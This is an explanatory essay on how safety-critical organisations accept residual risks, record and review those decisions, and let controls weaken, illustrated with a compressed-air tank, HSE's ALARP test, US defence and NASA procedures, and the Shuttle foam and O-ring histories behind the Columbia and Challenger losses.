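# Accepted risks and weakening safety controls in safety-critical organisations

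## Hazards, safety controls and accepted risks

A safety-critical organisation runs technology that can kill people or do comparable harm when it fails. Familiar examples are airlines, chemical plants, nuclear operators and space agencies, and companies that build advanced AI systems now face some of the same decisions. These organisations remove some of the dangers they know about. The rest become *accepted risks*, which means that someone with authority decides, on stated grounds, that the organisation will live with them, and the organisation relies on equipment, procedures and checks to prevent harm.

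A decision to accept a risk can become outdated. The hazard may grow, the controls may weaken, or people may forget why they accepted the risk, and there may be no visible sign of this for years. For example, NASA had long accepted that insulating foam broke off the Space Shuttle's fuel tank during launch, and in 2003 this hazard led to the loss of Columbia and its crew.

### A tank and its relief valve

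A factory's steel tank of compressed air can illustrate most of the vocabulary. A compressor fills the tank, and a pressure switch stops the compressor at 8 bar, about eight times atmospheric pressure. If the switch fails, the pressure keeps rising and could burst the tank. The tank also has a relief valve on top, which a spring holds shut until the pressure reaches 10 bar. The valve then opens and lets air escape.

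The compressed air is a *hazard*, a condition that can lead to harm. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, explains in *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for its own staff, that a *risk* has two parts, how likely the hazard is to do harm and how bad the harm would be. One entry in NASA's *Safety and Mission Assurance Acronyms, Abbreviations, and Definitions* (2018), a glossary for the agency and its contractors, adds a third part, the uncertainty about the other two. For example, two factories may both put the chance of a burst at one in a thousand per year, but the estimate is less certain if it comes from a guess than if it comes from decades of valve tests.

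A *safety control* is anything meant to prevent a hazard from causing harm or to limit the harm. It can be a device, a procedure, a limit, a check or a monitor. The relief valve is a safety control, and so are the pressure switch, the yearly inspection and the rule that keeps people out of the tank room while the compressor runs.

*Residual risk* is the risk that remains with the controls in place. Suppose, using invented figures, that the switch fails once in ten years and the valve fails to open one time in a hundred when it is needed. If the two failures are independent, the yearly chance of a burst is 1/10 × 1/100, or one in a thousand. This is the residual risk, and it is a hundred times smaller than the risk without the valve.

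An *anomaly* is an observed departure from what the design or the requirements allow, such as a valve that opens at 11 bar when it should open at 10. A *near miss* is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. For example, the factory has a near miss if the switch and the valve both fail, but a passing fitter happens to hear the compressor labouring and cuts the power.

Definitions of "near miss" vary. According to OSHwiki, an online encyclopaedia from the European Union's workplace safety agency, the international standard ISO 45001 counts any incident without injury or ill health as a near miss, while some researchers also include unsafe conditions that have not yet led to an incident. HSE's definition, which the manufacturers' organisation Make UK quotes in *3 steps to improve near miss reporting* (2024), requires an event with the potential to injure. A factory that uses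 the broadest definition will report many more near misses than an otherwise identical factory that uses a narrower one, so raw counts from different organisations are hard to compare.

A *waiver* is written permission to operate although a requirement is not met. For example, a factory holds a waiver if the rules require a valve inspection by March and it has written permission to wait for its June shutdown. Several entries in NASA's glossary tie this permission to a level of risk that someone has documented and accepted. A waiver is still different from an accepted risk, because a tank can meet every requirement, and so need no waiver, but carry a residual risk that someone must accept.

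A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. ASEMS Online's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) quotes a British defence standard that limits the claim to "a given application in a given environment". For the tank, the evidence might be the strength of the steel, the capacity of the valve and the valve's test record, and the conclusion might be that the tank is safe for air at 8 bar in that room. If the factory fills the tank with something other than air, the safety case no longer covers it.

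### Why some risk always remains

The factory could eliminate the hazard by emptying the tank, but then it would have no compressed air. The stored pressure is both the danger and the reason for owning the tank, and much the same is true of rocket fuel or a reactor core. HSE makes the general point that nobody can entirely eliminate the risk from an activity without stopping the activity, and that even a well-controlled risk will sometimes lead to harm.

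Adding controls can't remove all risk either, because controls can fail and can create new hazards. In its fuller principles for inspectors, HSE gives the example of scaffold fans, the projecting screens that protect passers-by from falling objects. The scaffolders who fit them may fall. HSE advises leaving the fans off if the risk to the scaffolders, even when properly controlled, would exceed the risk to the public.

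An organisation can accept some risk without doing anything wrong, but it needs a standard for how much may remain. The British standard is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). An operator weighs the risk that a safety measure would remove against the sacrifice it would require in money, time and trouble. HSE stresses that this is not an even balance. The operator must adopt the measure unless the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the benefit, so the law can require a measure even when the sacrifice exceeds the benefit. This test goes back to a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment about the roof and sides of a road in a coal mine. Spending £1m to spare five workers bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people obviously would not.

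HSE does not consider whether a particular company can afford a safety measure. It allows an old plant to keep a higher residual risk than a new one, because retrofitting usually costs more and the old plant may have few years left to run.

The test leaves much to judgement, because HSE has no formula for how much disproportion counts as gross, only the principle that the allowance should grow with the risk. In most cases inspectors skip the calculation and compare the plant with recognised good practice. That standard can become outdated, since HSE warns that new technology can make a higher one practicable. HSE also warns that a habit common to a whole industry may not be good practice at all. When weighing cost against risk, HSE normally starts from the present situation, which can mislead an operator who hasn't noticed that a control has weakened. An operator who believes that a relief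 valve works, when it has rusted shut, will weigh the price of a second valve against too low a risk and may reject it in good faith.

### NASA's definition, condition by condition

The Space Shuttle programme had a formal category for such risks, called "accepted risk". The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) reprints the definition, under which the threat from a specific circumstance is "known and understood", it "cannot be completely eliminated", and the circumstance that produces it is "considered unlikely to reoccur". On that basis, the circumstance is classed as "fully known" and a tolerable threat to a mission. This classification depends on each of the three conditions, any of which can be false.

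Understanding comes first because everything else depends on it. Suppose the factory's engineers know that the valve sometimes opens late and think dirt is the cause. They clean it every month and accept the remaining risk. If the true cause is a cracking spring, the cleaning achieves nothing, and their estimate of how late the valve might open has no basis. They are then running a different risk from the one they accepted. This failure is easy to miss because familiarity feels like understanding. People who have seen a valve open late twenty times may still have no idea why it does.

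The requirement that the threat "cannot be completely eliminated" is weak, because almost no hazard can be removed entirely while the work goes on. A factory could meet it and still decline a cheap second valve that would make a burst far less likely. ALARP is more demanding because the test is whether the next available measure is reasonably practicable, not whether the hazard can be eliminated. If a complete fix exists and the operator doesn't use it, the operator is choosing to keep a hazard it could remove. Cost may justify that choice, but the record should then give cost as the reason. A hazard that meets the requirement now can also stop meeting it later, if someone invents a complete fix.

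Unlike the other two claims, the claim that the circumstance is unlikely to recur can be checked in ordinary operation, because each recurrence is evidence against it. If the circumstance keeps recurring, the organisation needs either a repair or a new ground for accepting the risk, such as evidence that the event is frequent but harmless. After the accident, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board estimated that foam had come off one fitting on the Shuttle's fuel tank on roughly 10 percent of missions. At that rate, if flights are independent, the chance of foam coming off that fitting at least once in the next ten flights is about 65 percent, which is too high to call recurrence unlikely.

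A threat can meet all three conditions, being well understood, impossible to remove and rare, and still be intolerable because of the harm it would do. The Shuttle-era wording mentions neither severity nor the controls that limit the threat. NASA's later glossary handles severity better, because it requires an "acceptable risk" to meet criteria that the organisation set in advance, with the uncertainty taken into account.

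### Labels that look similar

Shuttle managers had other ways to deal with a problem besides accepting the risk. One was to label it "no safety-of-flight issue", which the Columbia Accident Investigation Board defines as a threat that was known and understood and posed no danger to crew or vehicle. Unlike accepting a risk, which acknowledges a danger, using this label meant claiming there was none. In the factory, a valve that might stick could be an accepted risk, while peeling paint on a valve would not be a safety issue.

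"In family" described a reportable problem that the programme had already experienced, analysed and understood. "Out of family" described performance outside the expected range or without precedent. Both terms are based on past experience, so neither shows by itself whether an event is dangerous. For example, a valve that opens late every winter is in family by the third winter, even though the fault remains. The programme could even classify performance beyond the permitted limits as in family, with specific approval.

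A closed anomaly is different again, because closure is an administrative step. When NASA declared an In-Flight Anomaly, a specific part of the agency had to resolve the problem before the next launch or prove that it did not threaten the vehicle or crew. Managers closed the anomaly when they agreed this had been done, but they did not always require that anyone had dealt with the cause. After a Shuttle lost a large piece of foam on a 1983 flight, managers closed the anomaly because technicians had repaired the damage to the spacecraft's heat-resistant tiles. The readiness documents for the next flight contained nothing about preventing foam loss.

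The labels matter because the factory has to keep testing the valve if it accepts the risk of sticking, but not if it decides that sticking is not a safety issue. NASA's offices did not maintain this distinction. In 1992 one office classified a loss of foam as an accepted risk while another classified the same event as no safety issue, and in October 2002 managers still disagreed about which label to use. The Board concluded that the distinction between the terms had become unclear, which obscured the conditions under which management would permit an increase in risk.

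### What can change after acceptance

A manager with the authority to do so has accepted the tank's one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of bursting and has properly documented the decision. The hazard, the control and the organisation's judgement can each now change without the others changing.

The hazard changes if the factory starts to store a flammable gas in the tank. A burst is no more likely than before, but now it may start a fire.

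Corrosion can weaken the control. If the valve corrodes until it fails one time in ten instead of one in a hundred, the yearly chance of a burst rises to one in a hundred, ten times what the manager accepted. Yet the chance of no burst in the next ten years only falls from about 99 percent to about 90 percent. Ten years without a burst is therefore very poor evidence that the valve still works, and someone has to test it to find out.

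People's judgement of a risk can change over time. Managers who once stopped the compressor whenever the valve opened late may later log the event and keep it running, even though the tank and valve have not changed. Such a change can be justified. HSE expects stronger controls when sound evidence shows that a hazard is worse than people thought, and accepts weaker ones when the hazard proves milder, so long as the risk stays as low as reasonably practicable. Problems arise when people change their judgement without evidence or fail to change it when the evidence changes.

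*Control drift* is the gradual weakening of a safety control through changes in how people use, maintain, fund or bypass it. *Wear* is the physical deterioration of a component with use or age. *Behavioural drift* is a change over time in what an AI system does in comparable situations, whatever the cause. A valve can easily undergo both wear and control drift, for example if it rusts and nobody tests it any more because the factory cut the maintenance budget.

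NASA's procedure for ground-based pressure vessels covers this range fairly well. It defines recertification as renewing an earlier certification, with adjustments for new information, changes in configuration or operation, and degradation of the equipment. The requirements for updating the Shuttle's hazard analyses were narrower. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found a process for writing the analyses during design and revisiting them when engineers changed a design or replaced a component, but no requirement to update them after an anomaly.

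## Deciding to accept a risk and recording the decision

An organisation can tell that an accepted risk has changed only if it wrote down what it accepted and why. A useful record sets out, in the order of the decision, the hazard and its worst credible outcome, the estimated severity and likelihood, the controls that people are relying on, and the reasons the organisation rejected further reductions. Someone with the right authority then signs to accept the risk for a stated period and on stated conditions.

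An organisation should sign off a risk only after assessing it. A UK government procedure for defence projects makes acceptance the final stage of risk management, after staff have assessed the risk against the requirements. If a manager promises to restart a plant before asking for the assessment, the engineers can only justify a decision he has already made.

Two American procedures show how large organisations handle these steps. One is the US military's standard for system safety, MIL-STD-882, whose revision E, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), still appears to be in use. GlobalSpec's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), a catalogue entry, lists a 2023 amendment to revision E as the current version, and the Department of the Air Force's *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), a supplement to its safety rules, still refers to revision E. The other is NASA's *Agency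 Risk Management Procedural Requirements* (2022), which runs until April 2027.

### Stating the hazard and rating the risk

The record needs a specific statement of the hazard. NASA's format has four parts: an existing condition, a possible departure from the plan, the thing it would affect and the consequence. For the factory's air tank, the statement might be that the relief valve opens late, so the pressure could exceed what the steel can hold, burst the tank and kill a fitter. An entry that reads only "relief valve problem" could mean anything from flaking paint to a cracked spring, and nobody could tell later whether it covered a new finding.

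The record should state the worst credible outcome, which is usually not the most likely one. Most late openings of the valve would do no harm, but the decision depends on the rare one that kills someone.

The Department of Defense sorts outcomes into four severity categories. "Catastrophic" covers a death, a permanent total disability, irreversible and significant environmental damage, or a loss of at least $10 million. At the other end, "negligible" covers injuries that cost no working days and losses below $100,000. Likelihood has five levels, from "frequent" to "improbable", which generally means less than one in a million. A sixth level, "eliminated", applies only when the hazard no longer exists, and no amount of training, warning or protective equipment can put a hazard there. Severity and likelihood together give the risk level:

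| Likelihood | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

The level of a risk determines who may accept it. Under the Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.88* (2020), an instruction on engineering defence systems, a programme manager can accept medium and low risks. Serious risks go to the level of the programme executive officer, and high risks go to the acquisition executive of the military service or of the whole department.

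On this matrix a burst tank is catastrophic, because it could kill. Its yearly chance of one in a thousand is far above one in a million, so the likelihood is at least "remote" and the risk at least serious. If the programme manager wrote "improbable" instead, the risk would become medium and he could accept it himself. The likelihood estimate therefore most needs a stated source, because a slightly optimistic one can keep the decision from reaching senior officials. The Department of Defense prefers measured failure rates to verbal descriptions and requires programmes to document any numerical definitions of probability they use.

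On the severity scale, one death and five hundred deaths both count as catastrophic, so two hazards of very different size can end up in the same box.

The Department of Defense mostly does not use likelihood to assess software risk, on the grounds that nobody can estimate the failure probability of a single software function from historical data. It assesses instead how much control the software has over dangerous hardware. If the software acts without any chance for someone to intervene, and an error could kill, the programme must analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. A programme that leaves this work incomplete must record a high risk. The programme manager can then either pay for the missing work or prepare a case for accepting the risk, which requires a senior official's signature.

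### Listing the controls and explaining why they are enough

The record should name each control and its expected effect, so that later test results can be compared with it. The Department of Defense ranks the options by effectiveness. The best is a design or material that removes the hazard. Next come design changes that make an accident less likely or less severe, then engineered devices, then warning systems. Signs, procedures, training and protective equipment come last. For the tank, the ranking runs from a process that needs no compressed air, through thicker steel, a relief valve and a pressure alarm, down to a "keep out" notice. Programmes should avoid relying only on signs, procedures, training and protective equipment for hazards in the two worst severity categories. They must also verify that the controls are installed and working.

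NASA and the Department of Defense both want evidence that the operator could not reasonably do more, but they set the standard differently. NASA requires a finding that people have done everything practical to remove or reduce a safety risk, and a record of the alternatives, with their advantages and drawbacks. The Department of Defense asks for the lowest acceptable risk within the constraints of cost, schedule and performance. This standard has no equivalent of Britain's "grossly disproportionate" test, so a tight budget has more influence on the outcome.

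Recording why an option was rejected is useful because the reasons can become outdated. A factory that turned down a second relief valve at £20,000 might want one at £2,000. If the record only says "not practicable", nobody will know to reconsider the valve when its price falls.

Small risks also add up. If an organisation accepts ten independent risks, each with a one in a thousand chance of causing an accident in a given year, the chance of at least one accident that year is about 1 percent. NASA therefore requires managers to track each accepted risk and the combined effect of them all.

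### Who signs, and who speaks for the people exposed

NASA makes a single manager, rather than a committee, accountable for each acceptance. The manager remains accountable for the decision even if he delegates the work. By contrast, issue 4 of a British defence standard, quoted in the UK government procedure, defines acceptance as a process by which "relevant stakeholders agree that risk may be accepted". Wide agreement brings in more knowledge, but when several people sign, each can assume that someone else checked the calculation.

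NASA gets some of the benefits of a committee by adding signatures from its Technical Authorities, who are specialists in safety, engineering or health. They say whether they think the technical case is sound, whether the manager has the authority to accept the risk and whether the risk is acceptable. If a Technical Authority disagrees, the decision moves up one level. Even if they all agree, the manager must report the acceptance one level up.

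The two systems also escalate decisions differently. At the Department of Defense, the risk's position in the matrix determines how senior the signatory must be, while NASA lets each unit agree on escalation thresholds with the level above it. A fixed matrix is easier to audit. Negotiated thresholds can fit very different missions, but their strictness depends on the people who negotiate them.

In both systems, people exposed to the danger have a say only through representatives. Before anyone accepts a serious or high military risk, a *user representative* must formally agree. For a test, the command or agency responsible for the people exposed fills this role. The Department of Defense requires the representative to be equivalent in rank to the official who accepts the risk. The representative also takes part in decisions about medium risks but has no formal veto over them. Medium risks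 include hazards that could kill soldiers but are classed as improbable.

NASA has no such cut-off. Whenever there is a risk to people, official spokespersons for those taking it, such as astronauts or pilots, must formally consent on their behalf, and so must their chain of supervisors. This protection is weaker for the general public because the NASA Administrator, who runs the agency that wants to fly, consents for them.

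NASA applies these rules to waivers that affect safety, relaxed safety requirements, cancelled tests and decisions to pass a major milestone with known risks outstanding, as well as to formal risk acceptances. A manager who drops a planned flight test to save money may therefore have to provide the same justification and signatures as one who openly accepts a hazard. The rules would be easy to avoid if they covered only decisions with "risk acceptance" in the title.

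### Conditions, triggers and expiry

An acceptance can be limited or ended in several ways. A *condition* limits what it covers, for example to air at no more than 8 bar. A *reopening trigger* is an event, such as a failed valve test, that sends the decision back to the signatory at once. An *expiry date* ends the permission even if no trigger has occurred.

The mandatory requirements in the 2012 text of the Department of Defense's MIL-STD-882E call for a new acceptance of the revised risk if accident reports, user feedback or experience with similar systems reveal a new hazard or a different level of risk. One system may also need separate acceptances for separate events, so permission to expose a test crew does not automatically extend to the whole fleet. The requirements set no expiry date for an acceptance, so an old one stays in force unless somebody notices the change and reassesses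 the risk.

NASA requires each record to state the assumptions behind the acceptance and an interval for reviewing them. It does not require triggering events or dates, as it does for risks that managers have decided to "watch". When one organisation takes delivery of a system from another, NASA requires the new owner to reconsider the risks that the supplier accepted, since it may have the money or freedom to reduce them.

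A review date is weaker than an expiry date because the plant keeps running on the old acceptance if everyone forgets the review. Permission with an expiry date lapses even if everyone forgets the date, and someone then has to renew it or stop work. Of the two systems, NASA's is better at making people re-examine old assumptions, but both allow operations to continue if they don't.

### What a record without accidents proves

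People often defend an acceptance by pointing out that nothing has gone wrong so far. How much this proves depends on the number of trials. Suppose that each trial has the same probability of failure, p, and that the trials are independent. The chance that n trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, a long run of successes would take remarkable luck. Statisticians commonly set the upper bound at the value of p for which a clean run would happen only 5 percent of the time. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives:

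p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure probability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

For more than a few dozen trials, the bound is close to 3 divided by n, so showing that a failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. The true rate may be much lower than the bound, and engineers may have other good evidence, such as strength calculations, but the failure-free record alone can't show that the rate is lower than the bound.

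The factory assumed that its relief valve fails one time in a hundred. To support that figure from tests alone, it would need about 300 successful tests in a row, which would take three centuries at one test a year. It could collect that many results sooner by pooling tests of many valves of the same type, if the other owners use and maintain theirs in the same way.

The calculation fails if conditions change, because the old and new trials then have different failure probabilities. Suppose the valve passed 60 tests with its original spring and 40 with a cheaper replacement. Unless the factory can show that the new spring is at least as good, only the last 40 tests count, and the upper bound is about 7 percent instead of 3. Age can have the same effect, since tests of a new valve provide little evidence about a rusty one. The calculation also fails if the trials aren't independent. A fitter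 who tests a hundred valves with one faulty gauge, for example, can record a hundred false passes.

The upper bound also depends on what counts as a trial. The relief valve only has to work when the pressure switch fails, so ten years without a burst may include just one trial of the valve, or none. One successful trial leaves an upper bound of 95 percent on the valve's probability of failure.

The same applies to any claim that a hazard is survivable, including NASA's use of past Shuttle flights to justify flying with foam loss. A flight on which no foam broke off cannot show whether a Shuttle would survive a foam strike. Spaceflight Now's compilation *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Findings* lists seven known losses of foam from one fitting in 72 missions with usable images. One of the seven was on Columbia's last flight, and the Shuttle survived the other six. Even if those six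 were comparable, they would only have shown that the chance of disaster after such a loss was below about 39 percent.

### A weak record and a sound one

Suppose that on 3 April a yearly test finds the tank's relief valve opening at 11 bar instead of 10. A new valve will take up to twelve weeks to arrive, and the factory wants to keep running. A weak acceptance record might read:

> The relief valve on the air tank opens slightly high. This is a known issue, and there have been no failures in 12 years. The risk is low. Staff should take care near the tank. It is OK to run until the new valve arrives. Maintenance team, 3 April.

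This record doesn't mention that anyone could die. Twelve successful yearly tests would only put an upper bound of 22 percent on the chance that the valve fails, and the latest test was arguably a failure. The instruction to "take care" is a control of the weakest type. No individual has signed the record. The risk is accepted "until new valve arrives", which could be indefinitely if the supplier cancels the order.

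A sound record for the same valve, again with invented figures, might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The relief valve opened at 11 bar on 3 April. It should open at 10. We do not know why. |
| Worst credible outcome | The pressure switch fails, the valve sticks, and the tank bursts and kills someone nearby. |
| Likelihood | The switch fails once in ten years. Until we find the fault, we assume that the valve fails one time in ten. The chance of a burst in twelve weeks is about 1 in 430, or 1 in 4,300 with a second switch. |
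| Controls | The existing switch stops the compressor at 8 bar. A second switch, with separate pipework and wiring, stops it at 9 bar. We assume that it fails one time in ten. The tank room stays locked while the compressor runs. A fitter tests both switches and the valve every week. |
| Options rejected | Shutting down for twelve weeks would cost £240,000. The spare valve at our other site is too small for this compressor. |
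| Conditions | The tank holds only air. Both switches are in service. |
| Signatures | The site director accepts the risk. The pressure engineer agrees with the assessment. The fitters' representative consents. |
| Reopening triggers | The valve opens above 11 bar, either switch fails a test, the supplier announces a delay, or we find the cause of the fault. |
| Expiry | 26 June. The compressor stops on that date unless the new valve is in place or the director signs a new record. |

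With the second switch, the chance of a burst over the twelve weeks is the same as it was with a healthy valve, provided the two switches fail independently. The second switch would give no protection against an electrical fault that disabled both, which is why their separate wiring is recorded. The valve's failure rate is a guess, but it is recorded as one, and the director may find out from the weekly tests if it is too optimistic.

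### The case against expiry dates

A sound record of an accepted risk would take a few hours to write, and a large plant may need hundreds of them. If a plant has 400 accepted risks that all expire every year, renewing them at two hours each takes 800 hours a year, and the director has about eight to sign each week. He will probably start signing them unread. Renewing a record this way is arguably worse than giving it no expiry date, because it puts a recent signature on an assessment that nobody has checked.

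This is a good argument against giving every risk the same expiry date. The plant can instead base its reviews on severity. Suppose that 20 of the 400 hazards could kill someone and 80 could cause serious injury. Spending eight hours every year on each of the 20, and four hours every two years on each of the 80, would take 320 hours a year. The plant could review the other 300 only when a trigger occurs. It would then spend less than half as much time overall, but four times as much on each of the deadliest hazards. NASA does something similar. It does not require the formal process for every minor risk, and managers of some cheaper missions can save their formal acceptances for milestone and flight readiness reviews, except where the safety of staff or the public is at stake.

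Severity is a better basis for this ranking than the overall risk level, because the overall level includes the likelihood estimate, which is the part most likely to be out of date. For example, a valve's failure may still be recorded as "improbable" after the valve has corroded. Severity ratings can be wrong too, so the plant should also check a random sample of the hazards it has rated as minor.

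Ranking reduces the workload, but a busy director can still renew a deadly risk without thinking. To help prevent this, each renewal could require new evidence, such as test results since the last signature, and the approval of someone more senior than the last person who signed. A director who has renewed a twelve-week acceptance four times has been running the tank on a bad valve for over a year, and he should have to explain to his own boss why the factory still hasn't replaced it.

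## How a known hazard comes to be accepted: the Space Shuttle's seals and foam

NASA repeatedly accepted two known hazards over many years, and each destroyed a Space Shuttle. Challenger broke apart during launch in January 1986, after hot gas leaked past a rubber seal in one of its booster rockets. Columbia broke apart on its return to Earth in February 2003, because foam from the fuel tank had hit its wing during launch sixteen days earlier. Everyone on board died in both accidents. Engineers and managers had discussed both problems in formal reviews and had signed papers allowing flights to continue.

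### Twenty years of labels for falling foam

The fuel tank needed foam because it held liquid oxygen and liquid hydrogen, the latter at about minus 253 degrees Celsius. Ice would have formed on a bare tank and could have broken off and hit the spacecraft. Machines sprayed on most of the foam in a layer one or two inches thick, but workers shaped thicker pieces by hand around some fittings, including the *bipod*, the forward mount that joined the tank to the spacecraft. The foam that hit Columbia came from the ramp-shaped piece on the left side of the bipod.

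The original design rules, which the Columbia Accident Investigation Board quotes, allowed no debris from the critical part of the tank during launch, apart from normal erosion of the insulation by heat. The spacecraft's heat-resistant tiles therefore only had to withstand impacts below 0.006 foot-pounds, roughly the energy of a paper clip falling off a desk. The Shuttle failed to meet these rules on its first flight, in 1981, when debris damage forced technicians to replace more than 300 tiles. Engineers said afterwards that they would have had difficulty clearing the flight if they had known about the debris in advance. Debris damaged the Shuttle on every later flight as well.

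NASA kept flying the Shuttle without ever meeting the rules. The table shows how managers classified some of the foam losses. Each mission had an "STS" number, but the numbers did not always follow launch order. STS-113, for example, flew before STS-107, Columbia's last mission.

| Date | Mission | Where the foam came from | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1983 | STS-7 | Left bipod ramp | In-flight anomaly |
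| January 1990 | STS-32R | Left bipod ramp and the tank's middle section | In-flight anomaly |
| June 1992 | STS-50 | Left bipod ramp | In-flight anomaly, which one office closed as an "accepted flight risk" |
| 1993 | STS-56 and STS-58 | Other parts of the tank | In-flight anomalies, closed as "in-family" |
| November 1997 | STS-87 | Panels near the booster mounts | "Out-of-family" in-flight anomaly, closed after ten more flights |
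| October 2002 | STS-112 | Left bipod ramp | "Action" |

The labels did not become steadily milder. Engineers took the 1997 damage more seriously than the 1993 damage, and the 1993 label did not apply to the ramp because the foam lost that year came from elsewhere.

Under the design rules any foam loss was a failure, but by 1997 engineers were judging damage by comparing it with that on earlier flights. Columbia returned from STS-87 with 308 marks, 109 of them more than an inch across, and the damage seemed serious because it was worse than on 71 similar flights. Engineers thinned the foam and made holes in it to release trapped gas. Managers then closed the anomaly because shedding had fallen to an "acceptable level", which, as the Board points out, was the level that had been usual before.

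Managers had also come to think of the damage as a maintenance cost. They expected to replace some tiles after each mission and budgeted for the work, so from 1990 they described foam as a "turnaround" issue, one that affected how soon a Shuttle could fly again.

After the 1990 foam loss, engineers concluded that gas trapped under the foam was popping it off, so they made vent holes. Tests after the Columbia accident suggested that other mechanisms were at work. NASA had also missed two more losses of ramp foam, from 1992 and 1994, which it found only when the investigators had it re-examine old images in 2003.

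In October 2002, a piece of ramp foam about 12 inches long broke off during STS-112 and tore the insulation on a booster. NASA's photo analysts recommended classifying the loss as an in-flight anomaly, as managers had done with every earlier ramp loss they knew of. Managers instead classified it as an "action", an assignment to find the cause and propose a fix. The report was due on 5 December, after the planned launch of STS-113 on 10 November, and the deadline later slipped until after STS-107. Because the loss was only an action, the rules did not require anyone to discuss it at the readiness review for STS-107, and the review documents do not mention it.

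### The argument for flying after STS-112

Managers discussed the foam on 31 October 2002, at the review for STS-113. The head of the tank project presented two slides that described the tank as safe to fly with "no added risk".

According to the slides, nobody had changed the ramp's design, process or equipment for 60 tanks. But the design had changed from tank 76 onwards, and STS-112 had used tank 115. Even if true, this would have been a poor argument, since an unchanged ramp that had already shed foam would presumably shed it again. The slides also reassured managers that the chance of foam loss was no higher than on earlier flights, which meant it had not fallen either.

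Another argument was that foam had never caused dangerous damage in 112 flights, three of which had lost ramp foam. The correct number was 111 by the Board's count of missions, but this makes little difference. The formula for a record without failures gives a 95 percent upper bound of about 2.7 percent on the chance of dangerous damage per flight. NASA had scheduled ten flights in less than 16 months. At 2.7 percent per flight, the chance of dangerous damage on at least one of them would be almost a quarter.

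Only the three flights that had lost ramp foam tested whether the Shuttle could survive such a loss, and their survival puts an upper bound of 63 percent on the chance of disaster per loss. Counting all six known survivals lowers the bound to 39 percent, but only if the old and new ramps are equivalent. Five of the six losses involved tanks built before the design change. If the change affected how the foam broke off or where it went, STS-112 was the only relevant survival, and the upper bound was 95 percent.

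NASA could have narrowed the uncertainty by firing foam at a wing, but before the accident it had not tested what ramp foam would do to a wing's leading edge. It did have an independent estimate from 1990, in which Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fishback put the chance of losing a Shuttle through tile failure at about 1 in 1,000 per mission, with debris responsible for about 40 percent of that risk. Their data were limited, and the foam that caused the loss of Columbia hit the leading edge, which was made of a different material from the tiles.

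NASA's safety office separately estimated, from 61 flights, a 99 percent chance that no foam would come off the same area on the next flight. Counting each tank's left and right ramps as two would explain the figure, because one loss in 122 ramps is 0.8 percent, while one loss in 61 flights is 1.6 percent. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board called the calculation "sleight-of-hand". Nobody had ever seen foam come off the right ramp, so counting both ramps halved the apparent risk. The 61 flights also began just after the previous known loss, so the estimate left out all three earlier ones. The two losses that NASA had overlooked fell within this period, and many flights had no usable images.

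The Board later found that ramp foam came off on about 10 percent of flights. At that rate, the chance of losing ramp foam on at least one of the next two flights, the second of which was Columbia's last, was about 19 percent, compared with 2 percent on NASA's estimate.

The managers at the review agreed to call the foam an accepted risk and signed the certificate for STS-113. Linda Ham, who attended the review and later led the management team for Columbia's last mission, reread the slides while Columbia was in orbit. She wrote to the Shuttle programme manager that the "rationale was lousy then and still is".

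### Erosion and waivers before Challenger

NASA had made similar decisions about the seals in the Shuttle's booster rockets. Each booster was built in segments, and the joints between them were sealed by pairs of rubber O-rings, a primary ring and a secondary one as backup. The official inquiry, the Rogers Commission, found in its *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* that NASA and the booster's manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, first failed to recognise that the joint was faulty, then failed to fix it, and finally treated it as an acceptable flight risk.

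The designers had not expected any damage to the O-rings. When hot gas eroded one on an early flight, engineers analysed the damage, concluded that the joint could tolerate it and accepted it. Later erosion seemed to confirm their analysis. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board compares the engineers' experience base to an elastic waistband that stretched as the damage grew.

In the air-tank example, the equivalent would be to raise the relief valve's permitted opening pressure from 10 bar to 11 because the tank had survived 11, then to 12 after it survived 12. Each survival is evidence about the steel, but the engineers still don't know why the valve opens late or how late it might open next time. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Rogers Commission, likewise objected that the rings were not designed to erode, so erosion was "a clue that something was wrong" and could not be evidence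 of safety.

In January 1985 a Shuttle launched after three nights on the pad at temperatures as low as 19°F (about −7°C). For the first time, gas got past a primary ring and reached the secondary one, and an engineer found the grease in the joint burnt black. The team decided to collect data on cold seals but did not hurry. They thought Florida was about as likely to have three such nights again soon as a hundred-year storm was to occur two years in a row.

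NASA had procedures for serious problems. According to the Rogers Commission, in December 1982 it listed the seals under "Criticality 1", the category for parts without a backup whose failure could destroy the Shuttle. NASA later moved the joint to a lower category for parts that had a backup. In July 1985, after damage to a secondary ring in a nozzle joint, the booster project imposed a *launch constraint*, which formally barred flights until someone resolved the problem.

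The project manager, Lawrence Mulloy, then regularly waived the constraint. The Rogers Commission found a recorded justification for the first waiver, which cited a leak check and a small-scale test in which rings had survived erosion. The entries for five later flights showed the constraint as lifted. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that the official who headed the final readiness review did not know about the constraint or the waivers. By then damage was routine, with erosion on seven of nine flights in the year before the accident.

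### Who had to prove what

The forecast for Challenger's launch was far colder than for any earlier launch. The evening before, 34 engineers and managers at three sites held a teleconference, and Morton Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting until it was at least 53°F (about 12°C). Mulloy objected, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" Thiokol's managers asked for a private discussion, then voted without the engineers to reverse the recommendation and accept the risk.

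That evening the engineers had to show that the launch was unsafe, whereas normally they had to show that it was safe. Roger Boisjoly of Thiokol thought that cold made the seals worse, but he admitted that he had no data to quantify the effect.

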